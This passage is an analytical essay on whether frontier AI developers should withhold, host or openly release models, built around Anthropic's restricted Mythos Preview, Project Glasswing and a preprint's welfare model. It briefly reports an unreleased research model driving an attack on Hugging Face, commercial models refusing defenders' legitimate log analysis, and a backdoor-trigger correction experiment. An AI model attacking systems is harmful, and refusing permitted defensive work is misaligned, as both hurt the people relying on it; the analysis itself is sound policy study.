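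Open-source maintainers, often volunteers, look after software that anyone may use and change. Willison (2026) collected accounts from two of them in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the core of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written security reports had changed within about a month from obvious nonsense to descriptions of real flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, said he was spending hours a day on such reports.

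Those reports were arriving before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so models already on sale probably produced most of them. Withholding one model doesn't spare maintainers this work, though releasing it would probably add more. Anthropic's programme included $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations alongside the $100 million in credits. The credits mainly help people find flaws, while donations can pay somebody to fix them, which maintainers had little time to do.

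### Outside researchers and ordinary users

Outside researchers can't check claims about a model they can't use. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, proposed that any laboratory releasing a frontier model should also publish a small "analog" with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters. The laboratory would train the analog on the same data and teach it to imitate the large model. Upadhyay and colleagues estimated that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759 to make and host, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model.

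The proposal depends on whether findings from small models apply to large ones. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment on models with a hidden flaw that made them misbehave when given a trigger phrase. Researchers found a correction inside a model with half a billion parameters and transferred it to models with 1.5 and 3 billion. The trigger had worked almost every time in those models, but after the transfer it worked less than 5% of the time. This result is encouraging, but frontier models are far larger than the ones tested.

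An analog would also help least when a developer withholds its model. The proposed duty begins when a laboratory deploys a frontier model, so a model that never leaves the company might not trigger it. And a small analog would lack the advanced abilities in dispute, so outsiders would need supervised access to the original to check a claim that it is too good at hacking.

The loss to ordinary users is the hardest to estimate, because a firm that never had a model can only guess what it is missing. Willison, a software developer outside Anthropic's programme, wrote that he could live with the restriction because the risks seemed credible. Customers are more likely to notice the loss of a model they already use, and a firm that has built a product on the model knows what it has lost. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic disabled some access to Fable 5, a model it had just released to the public, because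 of the export-control order, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026).

### People harmed by misuse

People have already used widely released models to do harm. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The victims included healthcare providers and emergency services, and some demands exceeded $500,000. People have also used open image generators to make fake sexual images of real people.

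These cases don't show the total harm that release causes, partly because nobody can monitor downloaded models. They don't show the marginal risk either. An experienced extortionist might have attacked some of the 17 organisations without Claude, but nobody knows how many. The same doubt applies to most published cases.

A model can cause harm even when its developer keeps it inside the company. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI investigated and found that the main driver of the attack was an internal research model that it had not released to anyone and was running with reduced safeguards.

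*Who Does Withholding Delay?* recounts how restrictions on released models then hindered Hugging Face. The company's staff wanted AI help to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models they tried first refused because the records contained real attack commands, so they finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. Hugging Face did not publish how much time it lost to the refusals, so the incident is good evidence that safeguards can obstruct defenders, but not of how often they do.

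### Costs that people see and costs they don't

In an 1850 essay, the French economist Frédéric Bastiat distinguished the effects of a decision that people see from those they don't. When someone misuses a released model, the victims are identifiable, and they can talk to reporters, sue, and ask why the developer released it. If a criminal breaks into a hospital's computers through a flaw that a withheld model would have found, the hospital blames the criminal and perhaps the company that wrote the software. It has no reason to think of the AI developer, and probably no way to learn that the model would have helped.

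The events of 2026 only partly fit this account. European banks knew exactly what they lacked, and they had central bankers to complain for them. Well-organised groups complain more loudly, so a developer that judges the harm from withholding by the complaints it receives will overestimate the share that falls on large institutions. Small clinics, schools and volunteer projects may lose more in total without anybody noticing.

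Misuse can also be hard to detect. A company may know that somebody stole its data but never learn whether the thief used AI, or whose model it was. The bias towards withholding should be strongest for a hosted model whose logs tie a crime to an account, and weakest for open weights, where the connection is hard to prove.

A developer could correct some of the bias by counting the defenders it turns away, asking how they managed without the model, and measuring how often its safeguards block legitimate work. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* lists six quantities nobody has measured that a sound release decision needs. They include how long different defenders take to find an adequate substitute, and how much harm would come from attackers who can act only because a model is easy to get.

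### The developer's own gains and losses

In that paper's model, a developer that looks only to its own interests picks the release policy with the highest value of

$$U = \pi - \chi J$$

Here π is the developer's profit under the policy, and J is the total expected harm, with later harm counting for less. J includes harm from attacks that succeed because defenders lacked the model. The term χ is the share of the harm that the developer bears, for example through lawsuits or lost customers. The formula leaves out the harm that other people bear and whatever users gain beyond the price they pay.

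Suppose broad release would earn a developer $300 million more than restricted access. Criminals would use the model to do $1 billion more damage, while defenders would use it to prevent $600 million of damage from other attacks, so total harm would rise by $400 million. A developer that bears 40% of all harm would lose $160 million from that increase but earn $300 million more, so it would release the model broadly.

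Suppose instead that the developer bears 40% of the damage people do with its model but none of the damage from attacks the model could have prevented, because nobody blames the developer for those attacks. Release now costs the developer $400 million, so it withholds the model.

The formula counts only profit, misuse and prevented attacks, and by that count release leaves society $100 million worse off. It leaves out what other users would gain from the model beyond what they pay. If they would gain more than $100 million, the developer is withholding a model that it should release. If they would gain less, withholding is right, but a developer that bears only 10% of the losses from misuse would still release the model, because it would earn $300 million and lose $100 million.

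The real value of χ is unknown, but it probably falls as the harm grows, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If a company is worth $50 billion and its model contributes to a disaster that costs $1 trillion, it can bear at most 5% of the loss. Revenue therefore biases a developer towards release most strongly where misuse would be worst. For smaller and more visible harms, fear of blame could outweigh the pull of revenue.

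Openness doesn't always bring in more revenue, either. A company that charges for access earns more by serving many customers, but it would lose much of that income if it published the weights. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that controlled access protects subscription revenue, usage data and customers' dependence on the developer, even when it gives defenders no head start. Anthropic charged a high price for its restricted model, and Mike Krieger, one of its leaders, told Reuters that the company had considered both safety and business needs when setting prices. Other companies gain from openness because publishing a good free model may reduce the value of a competitor's product or make their own the standard, while strangers bear the harm from any misuse.

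### Competitive pressure and the dropped pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the protections the company should have as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those protections were inadequate. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

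Competition gives a developer a reason to make such a change. If two companies have equally capable models and one pauses, its customers can move to the other, and so can some of the people it feared would misuse its model. The company that pauses loses revenue and prevents only the harm that people couldn't do with the rival's model. GPT-5.5, for example, soon matched Mythos Preview's first test result. CPO Magazine reported that OpenAI also offered a model to dozens of European organisations while their governments were still asking Anthropic for Mythos.

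But each company can make the same argument about the other. Both may then continue even though each would prefer that both stop. A promise to pause only with a clear lead constrains developers least in a close race, when they are most tempted to cut corners. Rivals could avoid this by agreeing on a common standard or accepting one from a government, but the standard would have to cover the companies close behind them.

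Developers sometimes accept a commercial loss despite competitive pressure. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models even though its policy no longer contained the old pledge. But outsiders can rely less on a voluntary pause than on a written commitment, because the company can end the pause without breaking a promise.

### Concentration of capability

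A developer that withholds a model can still use it. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by a model it had not released. Other mathematicians could read the results but couldn't put their own questions to the model. OpenAI chose which problems to attempt and learned before anyone else what such a model can do. If companies keep their best models for drug design, engineering or AI research to themselves, a few of them could gain a large advantage over universities, governments and smaller firms. An early lead could also grow if the model helps its developer build the next one.

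Developers can share much of a model's benefit by publishing its answers, without giving anyone a tool to misuse. Mathematicians, for example, can check a proof without knowing how the model found it. Releasing a model also doesn't make everyone equally able to use it. Moonshot AI recommends running its open-weight Kimi K3 on at least 64 specialised processors, which many universities can't afford. A release can narrow the gap between large and small organisations and still give attackers more capability in total.

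This reply is stronger for published theorems than for work that a company keeps secret. It also doesn't justify letting only OpenAI's staff choose the questions. Mathematicians could use the model on OpenAI's servers, or submit problems for OpenAI to run, without the company releasing the weights. If a developer withholds a model because of its hacking ability, that concern gives it little reason to refuse supervised use for mathematics. The developer may have other reasons, such as the cost of running the model or doubts about the model's conduct. Unless the developer says which reasons apply, outsiders can't tell how much of the concentration comes from caution.

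### Is "too dangerous to release" marketing?

Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is. Willison called such an announcement "a great way to build buzz" but expected that Anthropic's caution was justified in this case. The accusation of hype combines two claims, that the danger is exaggerated and that the developer is withholding the model for publicity. Outsiders can test the first much more easily than the second.

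Willison checked one example himself. An Anthropic researcher had said that the model found a 27-year-old bug that let anyone crash a computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Willison found the fix, dated 25 March 2026, in OpenBSD's public records and confirmed that the surrounding code was about 27 years old. One bug is weak evidence of how often the model finds serious flaws, but the claim was specific enough that someone outside the company could have disproved it.

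Anthropic's larger claims rest partly on its own tests. Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. AISI's tests also support a large advance, and so do the long repair lists of the banks, which had to pay for the model. This evidence makes it unlikely that Anthropic invented the danger, but it doesn't show that the public would have done great harm with the model.

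The evidence on motive is weaker. The charge would gain support if outside testers found the withheld model no better than those on sale, or if the developer ended a restriction when it needed revenue, without improving its safeguards. Internal messages about publicity would be stronger evidence, but outsiders rarely see them. The charge would lose support if the developer gave up large sales, let independent testers publish unfavourable results, and said in advance what would end the restriction.

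By these standards, the record on Mythos Preview is mixed. Anthropic submitted the model to outside testing and gave up sales to the general public, but still sold it to selected customers at a high price. OpenAI's public release of GPT-5.5 suggests either that a developer could offer similar hacking ability more widely with safeguards or that OpenAI accepted a risk Anthropic would not. Anthropic's decision may have been sincere, with publicity a welcome side effect. Its motive matters much less to a bank deciding how quickly to repair its systems than whether the model can find the flaws.

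## Comparing the options with numbers

A developer that knows who loses under each option still has to compare the losses, which fall on different people, come at different times, and range from nearly certain to very unlikely. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* combines them in one calculation that ranks four release policies by their effect on society as a whole. The paper also has a narrower formula for a developer's private interests.

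Daniel Commey wrote this preprint alone and used AI tools to develop the text and code. Its inputs are illustrative assumptions rather than estimates, so a developer can't take the right policy for a real model directly from its results. The formulas are more useful than the rankings because most are short enough to check by hand, and they show how changing one assumption changes the answer.

### Three groups and four policies

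Commey divides the people who would use the model to attack or defend into three groups. *Sophisticated adversaries*, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the developer withholds its model. They may steal the weights, train an imitation on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary, build their own model or use a rival's. *Opportunists* misuse a model only if it is easy to get. *Defenders*, the many separate organisations and volunteers who protect software, also look for substitutes.

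Adversaries and defenders each have a substitute rate. The baseline rate for adversaries is 0.95 a year, which gives an average wait of 1/0.95, or about 1.05 years. The defenders' rate is 0.70, which gives about 1.43 years. Rates from independent routes add up, so an adversary with a rate of 0.50 from rivals' releases and 0.45 from theft has a total rate of 0.95. Each rate is constant over time, so a group that has searched for a year without success is no closer to succeeding than on the first day. A constant rate fits theft, which could happen at any time, better than a rival's model that everyone expects in the spring.

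The developer chooses among four policies:

- Under controlled access, it hosts the model or decides who may use it.
- Under a defender-first window, it gives selected defenders the model at once and publishes the weights, with safeguards, on a set date.
- With safeguarded open weights, it publishes the weights immediately. Skilled users can remove the safeguards, but casual ones may not.
- With minimally restricted open weights, it publishes the model with few safeguards.

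This list doesn't include a hosted model that any paying customer can use, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic sell most of their models. Controlled access comes closest, but in the baseline it reaches few defenders and brings small benefits. A hosted model on general sale would reach more defenders and bring larger benefits, and the developer could still monitor and withdraw it. A developer considering that option should add it as a fifth policy. In the calculations below, "broad release" means open weights.

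The calculation scores each policy by its welfare, W:

$$W = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t}\,[\,b(t) - H(t)\,]\,dt - I$$

Here b is the yearly benefit of access, H is the yearly harm, and ρ is the discount rate, which makes later benefits and harms count for less. At the baseline rate of 0.35, a benefit one year away counts for 70% of its full value, and a benefit five years away counts for 17%. A steady benefit of 1 a year forever is worth 1/0.35, or about 2.86.

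The last term, I, is a one-time loss from things the developer can't undo, such as the spread of copies of the weights. Controlled access can also lead to such a loss, for example if someone breaks into the developer's systems or a government takes control of them.

Harm has two parts. The first is harm from opportunists, which is steady from year to year. Controlled access lets through 4% of it in the baseline, and safeguarded open weights let through 38%. The second part depends on the gap between what adversaries and defenders can do, and each widening of the gap adds more harm than the last.

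### Whom restriction delays

Someone who gets the model today has it for 2.86 discounted years, since a year of access counts for less the later it comes. Someone who has to find a substitute misses the early years, which count the most. Averaged over all the possible waits, the discounted access time under restriction is

$$A = \frac{1}{\rho}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \rho}$$

where λ is the group's substitute rate. For adversaries the second fraction is 0.95/1.30, or 0.73, which gives 2.09 discounted years. For defenders it is 0.70/1.05, or 0.67, which gives 1.90. Restriction costs the adversaries 0.77 discounted years and the defenders 0.95.

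The fraction always rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries more discounted access time than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. The discount rate changes the size of the advantage but not which side has it.

It is unclear whether adversaries are faster. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months between closed and open models on hacking, but this doesn't show which side is faster, because attackers and defenders can download the same open model on the same day. Commey assumes that the two groups search independently, which rules out both getting the capability from the same release and so exaggerates how long only one side has it.

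Attackers can get powerful models in some ways that honest defenders can't, such as theft, but defenders can buy access to a rival's hosted model and use it openly. A company checking its own network could do that with GPT-5.5, so defenders may have gotten a suitable model for that task sooner than attackers did. If so, withholding Claude Mythos Preview delayed attackers more than it delayed defenders, though it didn't help defenders who needed abilities that GPT-5.5 lacked.

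### One year after the decision

A developer may find it easier to ask how much capability release would add to each group by a particular date. By the end of a year, a group with substitute rate λ has a probability of 1 − e^(−λ) of having a substitute anyway. Release adds only the remaining e^(−λ), multiplied by how useful the model is to that group. If it is equally useful to everyone, with a usefulness of 1, the baseline rates give these results:

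| Group | Substitute rate per year | Chance of a substitute within a year | Capability that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | About 0 | About 0% | Nearly 1 |

Release adds more to defenders' capability than to adversaries', but it adds most to that of opportunists, who would otherwise have none. The developer also has to estimate how much harm each group would do or prevent with a unit of capability. Suppose a unit does as much harm in adversaries' hands as it prevents in defenders' hands, and one-tenth as much harm in opportunists' hands. Release then adds 0.49 of harm and prevents 0.50, so any irreversible loss above 0.01 would make it a mistake. If a unit does one-fifth as much harm in opportunists' hands, release adds 0.59 of harm while still preventing 0.50, and is a mistake even without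 an irreversible loss.

The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (rates of 2 and 0.5), but each adversary gets five times as much use out of the model as each defender. Release then adds 0.68 to adversaries' capability and 0.61 to defenders'. In another example, defenders find substitutes much faster than adversaries (1.5 against 0.2), and release adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders.

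### The rate above which broad release wins

A simpler version of the calculation counts every unit of capability equally, however wide the gap between the two sides. It gives a substitute rate for adversaries above which broad release is better than controlled access. In an invented example, the discount rate is 0.35 and adversaries with the capability do 1.1 units of harm a year. If they could never find a substitute, broad release would be worse than controlled access by 2 units in total, counting all other benefits and harms.

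Adversaries who get the model on the first day do 1.1/0.35, or 3.14 units of discounted harm. If they would have found a substitute anyway, part of that harm happens under controlled access too, and release isn't responsible for it. That part is λ/(λ + 0.35), the same fraction as before. Release breaks even when 3.14 multiplied by this fraction equals 2, which means a fraction of 0.636. In general, if D is the disadvantage of release at zero substitution and h is the adversaries' yearly harm, the threshold is

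$$\lambda^{*} = \rho\,\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}, \qquad \theta = \frac{\rho D}{h}$$

With the invented inputs, θ is 0.35 × 2/1.1, or 0.636, and the threshold is about 0.61 a year, which means an average wait of about 20 months. Broad release is better if adversaries would find a substitute sooner than that on average. At the baseline rate of 0.95, it is better by about 0.30 units.

The threshold is very sensitive to the guesses behind it. Raising the disadvantage from 2 to 2.5 moves the threshold to about 1.36 a year, so adversaries would have to find a substitute within about 9 months on average for release to be better. If the disadvantage is more than 3.14, no threshold exists and controlled access is better however fast adversaries find substitutes, because opportunists and irreversible losses alone do enough harm to make release worse. If release has no disadvantage even at a substitution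 rate of zero, it is better at every rate.

The threshold is therefore most useful for testing an argument. Someone who says that "attackers will have this soon anyway" is making a claim about λ and can say how soon. The formula then shows how large the other harms of release would have to be for that claim not to change the decision.

In the extreme case, a hostile state may already have an equivalent model. Withholding can't take that capability away, so the developer leaves that state out of the comparison. The developer then weighs the misuse and irreversible losses that withholding would prevent against the protection and other benefits that wide release would provide.

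### 2,048 sets of inputs

Commey also ran the full calculation, in which wider gaps do disproportionately more damage. With the baseline inputs, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scored slightly better than safeguarded open weights. The program's search was capped at two years, and he warns against treating a result so close to that limit as a recommendation.

He then varied thirteen inputs together, using 2,048 combinations spread evenly over the ranges he had chosen, and recorded which policy had the highest welfare for each. He repeated this with narrower and wider ranges.

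| Policy | Welfare at the baseline | Share of points where it is best | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

These shares are not probabilities. Safeguarded open weights are best at 43.6% of the points, but this doesn't mean they have a 43.6% chance of being the right choice for a real model. The points are spread evenly to explore the calculation, and nobody has shown that they are equally likely in the real world. If an analyst extends the range for opportunistic misuse upwards, more points have severe misuse and controlled access is best more often, even though nothing in the world has changed. Controlled access was best at 7.7% of the points with the narrow ranges and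 32.3% with the wide ones.

How the results change with each input is more informative than the totals. Controlled access is best at 2.5% of points in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and at 38.2% in the highest. The rate at which adversaries find substitutes matters less, with controlled access best at 25.3% of points in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest. As independent defenders become more productive, the share of points where safeguarded open weights are best rises from 26.8% to 60.4%. A developer with a limited research budget would therefore learn more from studying opportunistic misuse and defenders' output than from refining its estimate of how fast a foreign intelligence agency could find a substitute.

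The assumed benefits of openness matter just as much. In the baseline, safeguarded open weights bring benefits of 0.34 a year and controlled access brings 0.08. Over time the difference adds up to 0.26/0.35, or 0.74 units, almost twice the irreversible loss of 0.38 assumed for publishing the weights. If all four policies brought the same benefits, controlled access would move from third place to first. The higher benefits represent things like privacy, local control and competition, which are real but which nobody has measured on this scale. Commey calls the order of the benefits his most consequential structural assumption. He varied their overall size but kept the order of the three more open policies fixed, and he never varied the discount rate.

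Minimally restricted weights do badly because even removable safeguards prevent some misuse. The baseline assumes that these safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13%. Removing them is better only when there is very little misuse to prevent or when they interfere with a lot of defensive work.

The choice between a defender-first window and immediate release depends partly on how quickly people can put the model to use. Commey started from the baseline and added delays between publication and effective use. Immediate release of safeguarded weights outperformed the defender-first window only when defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated adversaries did.

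Giving defenders the new model first does much better in the calculation in *The Oracle's Gambit*, where it is the best policy in 80% to 95% of random draws, depending on which model the developer is releasing. But adversaries in that game cannot find a substitute before the developer releases the model to them. Five simulated security experts, all played by GPT-5.1, supplied the inputs for what each model can do. The two calculations disagree largely because of their assumptions, so the higher percentages don't confirm that a head start is usually best.

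### The value of waiting

The comparisons so far assume that the developer decides once, with the knowledge it has, but it could also wait and learn more. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) studies a similar choice between developing a piece of land now, which is permanent, and preserving it, which leaves both options open. The OECD, an intergovernmental economics body, describes the "quasi-option value" of waiting as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

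Suppose a developer is considering publishing a model's weights. Publishing them would bring $100 million of benefits in the first year. After that, there is an 80% chance that the model proves safe and brings another $500 million, and a 20% chance that it proves dangerous and does $1 billion of damage. If the developer publishes now, the expected value is $100 million + $400 million − $200 million, or $300 million. If it waits a year and learns for certain whether the model is safe, it publishes only if it is. It gives up the first year's benefits but avoids all the damage, for an expected value of $400 million, which is $100 million more than publishing now.

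Now suppose the first year's benefits are $300 million, perhaps because many organisations need the model for urgent repairs. Publishing now is worth $500 million and waiting is still worth $400 million, so the developer should publish, even though it can't undo the decision and would learn the truth within a year. In this set-up, the developer should wait when the expected damage that waiting would avoid exceeds the benefit it gives up, a rule that Fisher and Hanemann (1985) worked out in *Quasi-Option Value*. Here the avoidable damage is 20% of $1 billion, or $200 million, which is less than the $300 million given up. Fisher and Hanemann stress that irreversibility alone is not a reason to refuse an action.

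An option to postpone is worth nothing if the decision-maker learns nothing in the meantime, as Fisher (1997) points out in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. If a year of tests would catch a dangerous model only half the time, waiting and releasing come out equal in the first example, because the developer gives up $100 million of benefits and avoids $100 million of expected damage. If the tests would catch nothing, waiting costs $100 million. A developer that delays a release should therefore be able to name the test, repair or outside event it is waiting for.

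Hosting the model changes the calculation because the developer can withdraw it. A developer that hosts the model for the first year and then learns it is dangerous can still avoid the later damage, while keeping the first year's benefits. Waiting is then better only if a year of hosted use would do more harm than good. This is a strong argument for trying hosted release before open weights, but it is weaker if users could do something irreversible within that year, such as training an imitation on the model's answers.

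### Learning by waiting and learning by use

Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt a risky technology, largely because they make different assumptions about how people discover its dangers. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that information about the dangers arrives with time, however many people use the technology. In its model, an economy can move from an old technology to a new one that grows faster but may turn out to cause a disaster. After a disaster, some of the industries that adopted the new technology can't go back to the old one.

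Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one is coming. For example, suppose people start out believing there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and that if so, it arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year. After two years without a disaster, their estimate should fall to about 8%. The best path is to adopt slowly at first, starting where possible damage is smallest, and to speed up as confidence grows.

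Acemoglu and Lensman also find that faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong, and when its benefits are growing quickly, a short delay gives up only a small share of the total benefit. The journal version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), limits this result to cases where the damage would be large. The result applies better to a whole technology than to one AI model, because a particular model doesn't improve while the developer waits, and it loses value as rivals catch up.

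Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms appear only when people use the technology, and appear sooner the more they use it. Suppose that use brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that there is a 40% chance it also does damage of 3 per period, and that results in the second period count 90% as much as those in the first. The expected result in the first period is 1 − 1.2, a loss of 0.2. But full use reveals whether the damage is real, and people continue into the second period only if it isn't, which adds an expected 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. The expected total is a gain of 0.34, so it is worth accepting an expected loss at first to learn whether the technology is harmful.

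This works because people can stop. If they can't, a partial release may be best. In the same set-up with a 30% chance of damage, releasing the model to about 60% of users first is worth 0.28, compared with 0.19 for releasing it to everyone at once and 0.09 for waiting a period without learning anything. The partial release provides some information while limiting how much can't be reversed.

Frontier models involve both kinds of learning. A developer doesn't need public use to find out whether a model can break into a test network, because its own staff and AISI can measure that. Fisher and Hanemann similarly argued that people can usually research environmental damage without developing the land. But a small hosted release could show how many opportunists would misuse a model and how often its filters would block a hospital's security team, which laboratory tests can't show. The need to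 learn more can therefore support either delay or a limited release, depending on what the developer needs to know.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine the two kinds of learning. They model a regulator overseeing a company that knows more than the regulator does and may care too little about harm to others. They prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company may expand at each date and adjusting the cap as information arrives. The cap limits a company that would rush. A company that expands more slowly than the cap allows does so to be able to stop if bad news comes, and that caution also helps society.

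A developer could set such a cap for itself, for example by limiting how many customers it admits each month until it has reviewed the misuse reports from the previous group. The guarantee holds regardless of what the company knows and, within the range the paper covers, how selfish it is. But it requires the regulator to start with a probability that the technology is dangerous.

### Catastrophes without a probability

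All these calculations require someone to put a number on the worst outcomes. Commey takes the social cost of a catastrophe as an input rather than estimating it, though this input can easily decide the result.

In the threshold example, broad release won by about 0.30 units at the baseline substitute rate. Suppose that release also adds a small chance of a catastrophe that does 1,000 units of harm, more than 300 times the harm that adversaries do in the rest of the example. An added probability of 1 in 10,000 adds 0.1 units of expected harm, and release still wins. An added probability of 1 in 1,000 adds a full unit, and release loses by about 0.70 units. The better option changes at about 3 in 10,000. No test of a new model can distinguish between these probabilities, and there is no record of similar events from which to estimate them.

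*Dark Speculation* (2025) describes two obstacles. People can list some harmful events but have no basis for giving them probabilities, and nobody has thought of others yet. More data could eventually help with the first problem. The second is harder, because a calculation leaves out any event its author failed to imagine, and the result doesn't show that anything is missing. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question how developers should make trade-offs in deployment decisions when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to quantify.

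Experience gives little reassurance about rare disasters. In the earlier example, two quiet years lowered the estimated probability of a coming disaster from 20% to about 8%, because a real danger would probably have become apparent by then. If a real danger would cause a disaster at a rate of only 0.01 a year, two quiet years lower the probability only to 19.7%. Learning by use helps even less with a catastrophe that happens all at once, because the first clear sign of danger may be the catastrophe itself.

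A high discount rate can also make a distant catastrophe look negligible. At a rate of 0.35, harm ten years away counts for 3% of its full value. That rate may be reasonable for the commercial value of a model that rivals will soon overtake, but it makes little sense for deaths. A developer should discount commercial value and deaths separately, or at least check whether its conclusion holds at a much lower rate for lasting harm.

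Developers could ignore probabilities and choose the policy with the least bad worst case, but this rule gives a clear answer only if one option's worst case is plainly less severe or easier to stop. People who disagree about release usually disagree about that too. Withholding, like release, has terrible worst cases. Thieves could steal the weights, a hospital system could fail because its defenders lacked the model, or the model could do serious harm from inside the company, as OpenAI's unreleased research model did in the attack on Hugging Face.

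A break-even calculation is more practical. The developer works out how large the added probability of catastrophe would have to be to reverse its decision, as in the figure of 3 in 10,000 above, rather than estimating the probability itself. It then checks whether its evidence can rule out an increase that large. It should do the same for the catastrophes that withholding might make more likely. If the evidence can rule out 1 in 10 but not 3 in 10,000, the calculation neither supports release nor shows that release is wrong. The people deciding then have to use their judgement, and an exact-looking welfare score would hide that from anyone who reviews the decision.

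The break-even probability also differs for each form of access. If the developer is worried that someone will use the model for a long, complicated attack, hosting the model gives it many chances to notice and cut off access, which it wouldn't have after releasing the weights. The developer may therefore be able to rule out a probability of harm as high as break-even for the hosted model, even if it can't for open weights. Hosting protects much less against a single answer that someone could use later, or a model that acts against its developer's instructions.

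## Giving selected defenders access first

Giving selected defenders access first works only if they protect their systems before attackers get a comparable model. Anthropic tried this with Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations in April 2026 and to about 150 more in June. The project's published counts show that the model found flaws quickly but people were slow to fix many of them.

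### The announcement of 7 April 2026

Anthropic announced the model and the programme together in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It wrote that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Besides the old OpenBSD bug, its examples included a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to go from an ordinary user's access to full control of the machine.

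Anthropic restricted the model because it expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would use them carelessly, and wanted defenders to start early. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs, and planned to try new ones on a less capable model first. According to *Overview*, hugobowne's summary of the safety report Anthropic published with the model, the company's scaling policy did not require the restriction.

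thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts the decision with OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, when nobody knew what harm the model might do. The feared harm from Mythos Preview was specific: anyone with a credit card could have obtained working attacks on most of the world's software. This is a strong argument against selling the model without safeguards. It is weaker against a version with hacking blocked, which Anthropic released two months later as Claude Fable 5.

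Members used the model only for defence, through Anthropic's API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They didn't receive the weights. Anthropic expected them to search code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, secure computers and other devices on their networks, and carry out penetration tests (attacks on a system with its owner's permission). Usage credits of up to $100 million covered much of this work, and members would pay for use after that.

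Project Glasswing began as controlled access to Mythos Preview for defensive work, not as a head start of fixed length before a public release. Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available, though it hoped to release models of similar ability once it had better safeguards.

### Choosing members and sharing findings

The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Most of the launch partners make products that many others depend on, so one repair by one of them can protect millions of people outside the programme.

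Anthropic applied the same reasoning when it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new member's code could be catastrophic, and for most members, it could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

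Choosing defenders by how many people they reach makes good use of a few places, but it favours large organisations. A town's water company would rarely qualify, even if losing its service would be a disaster for the town, so it would have to rely on its software suppliers being members. In October 2026 Anthropic moved existing members into one of three access tiers in its Cyber Verification Program, which other security teams can apply to join.

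Members were supposed to share information and good practice as far as they could. Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days and published its first results after 45. But the agreements members signed also contained confidentiality terms (Babu, 2026, *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others*). Anthropic said its partners had asked for these terms because they were about to share sensitive findings and feared that attackers would target them.

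About five weeks after the launch, Anthropic began telling members they could share findings, tools and code with outsiders, including other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the press, as long as they followed responsible-disclosure norms. Secrecy makes sense while a company is repairing its own product, but when several companies have the same weakness, secrecy also stops the first one that finds it from warning the others. Members would have been able to use more of the head start if the agreement had allowed warnings about shared flaws from the first day.

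### What the model found

After a month, the roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla's result is more informative than the total because it can be compared with an older model's, although the two searches covered different versions and may have involved different amounts of effort.

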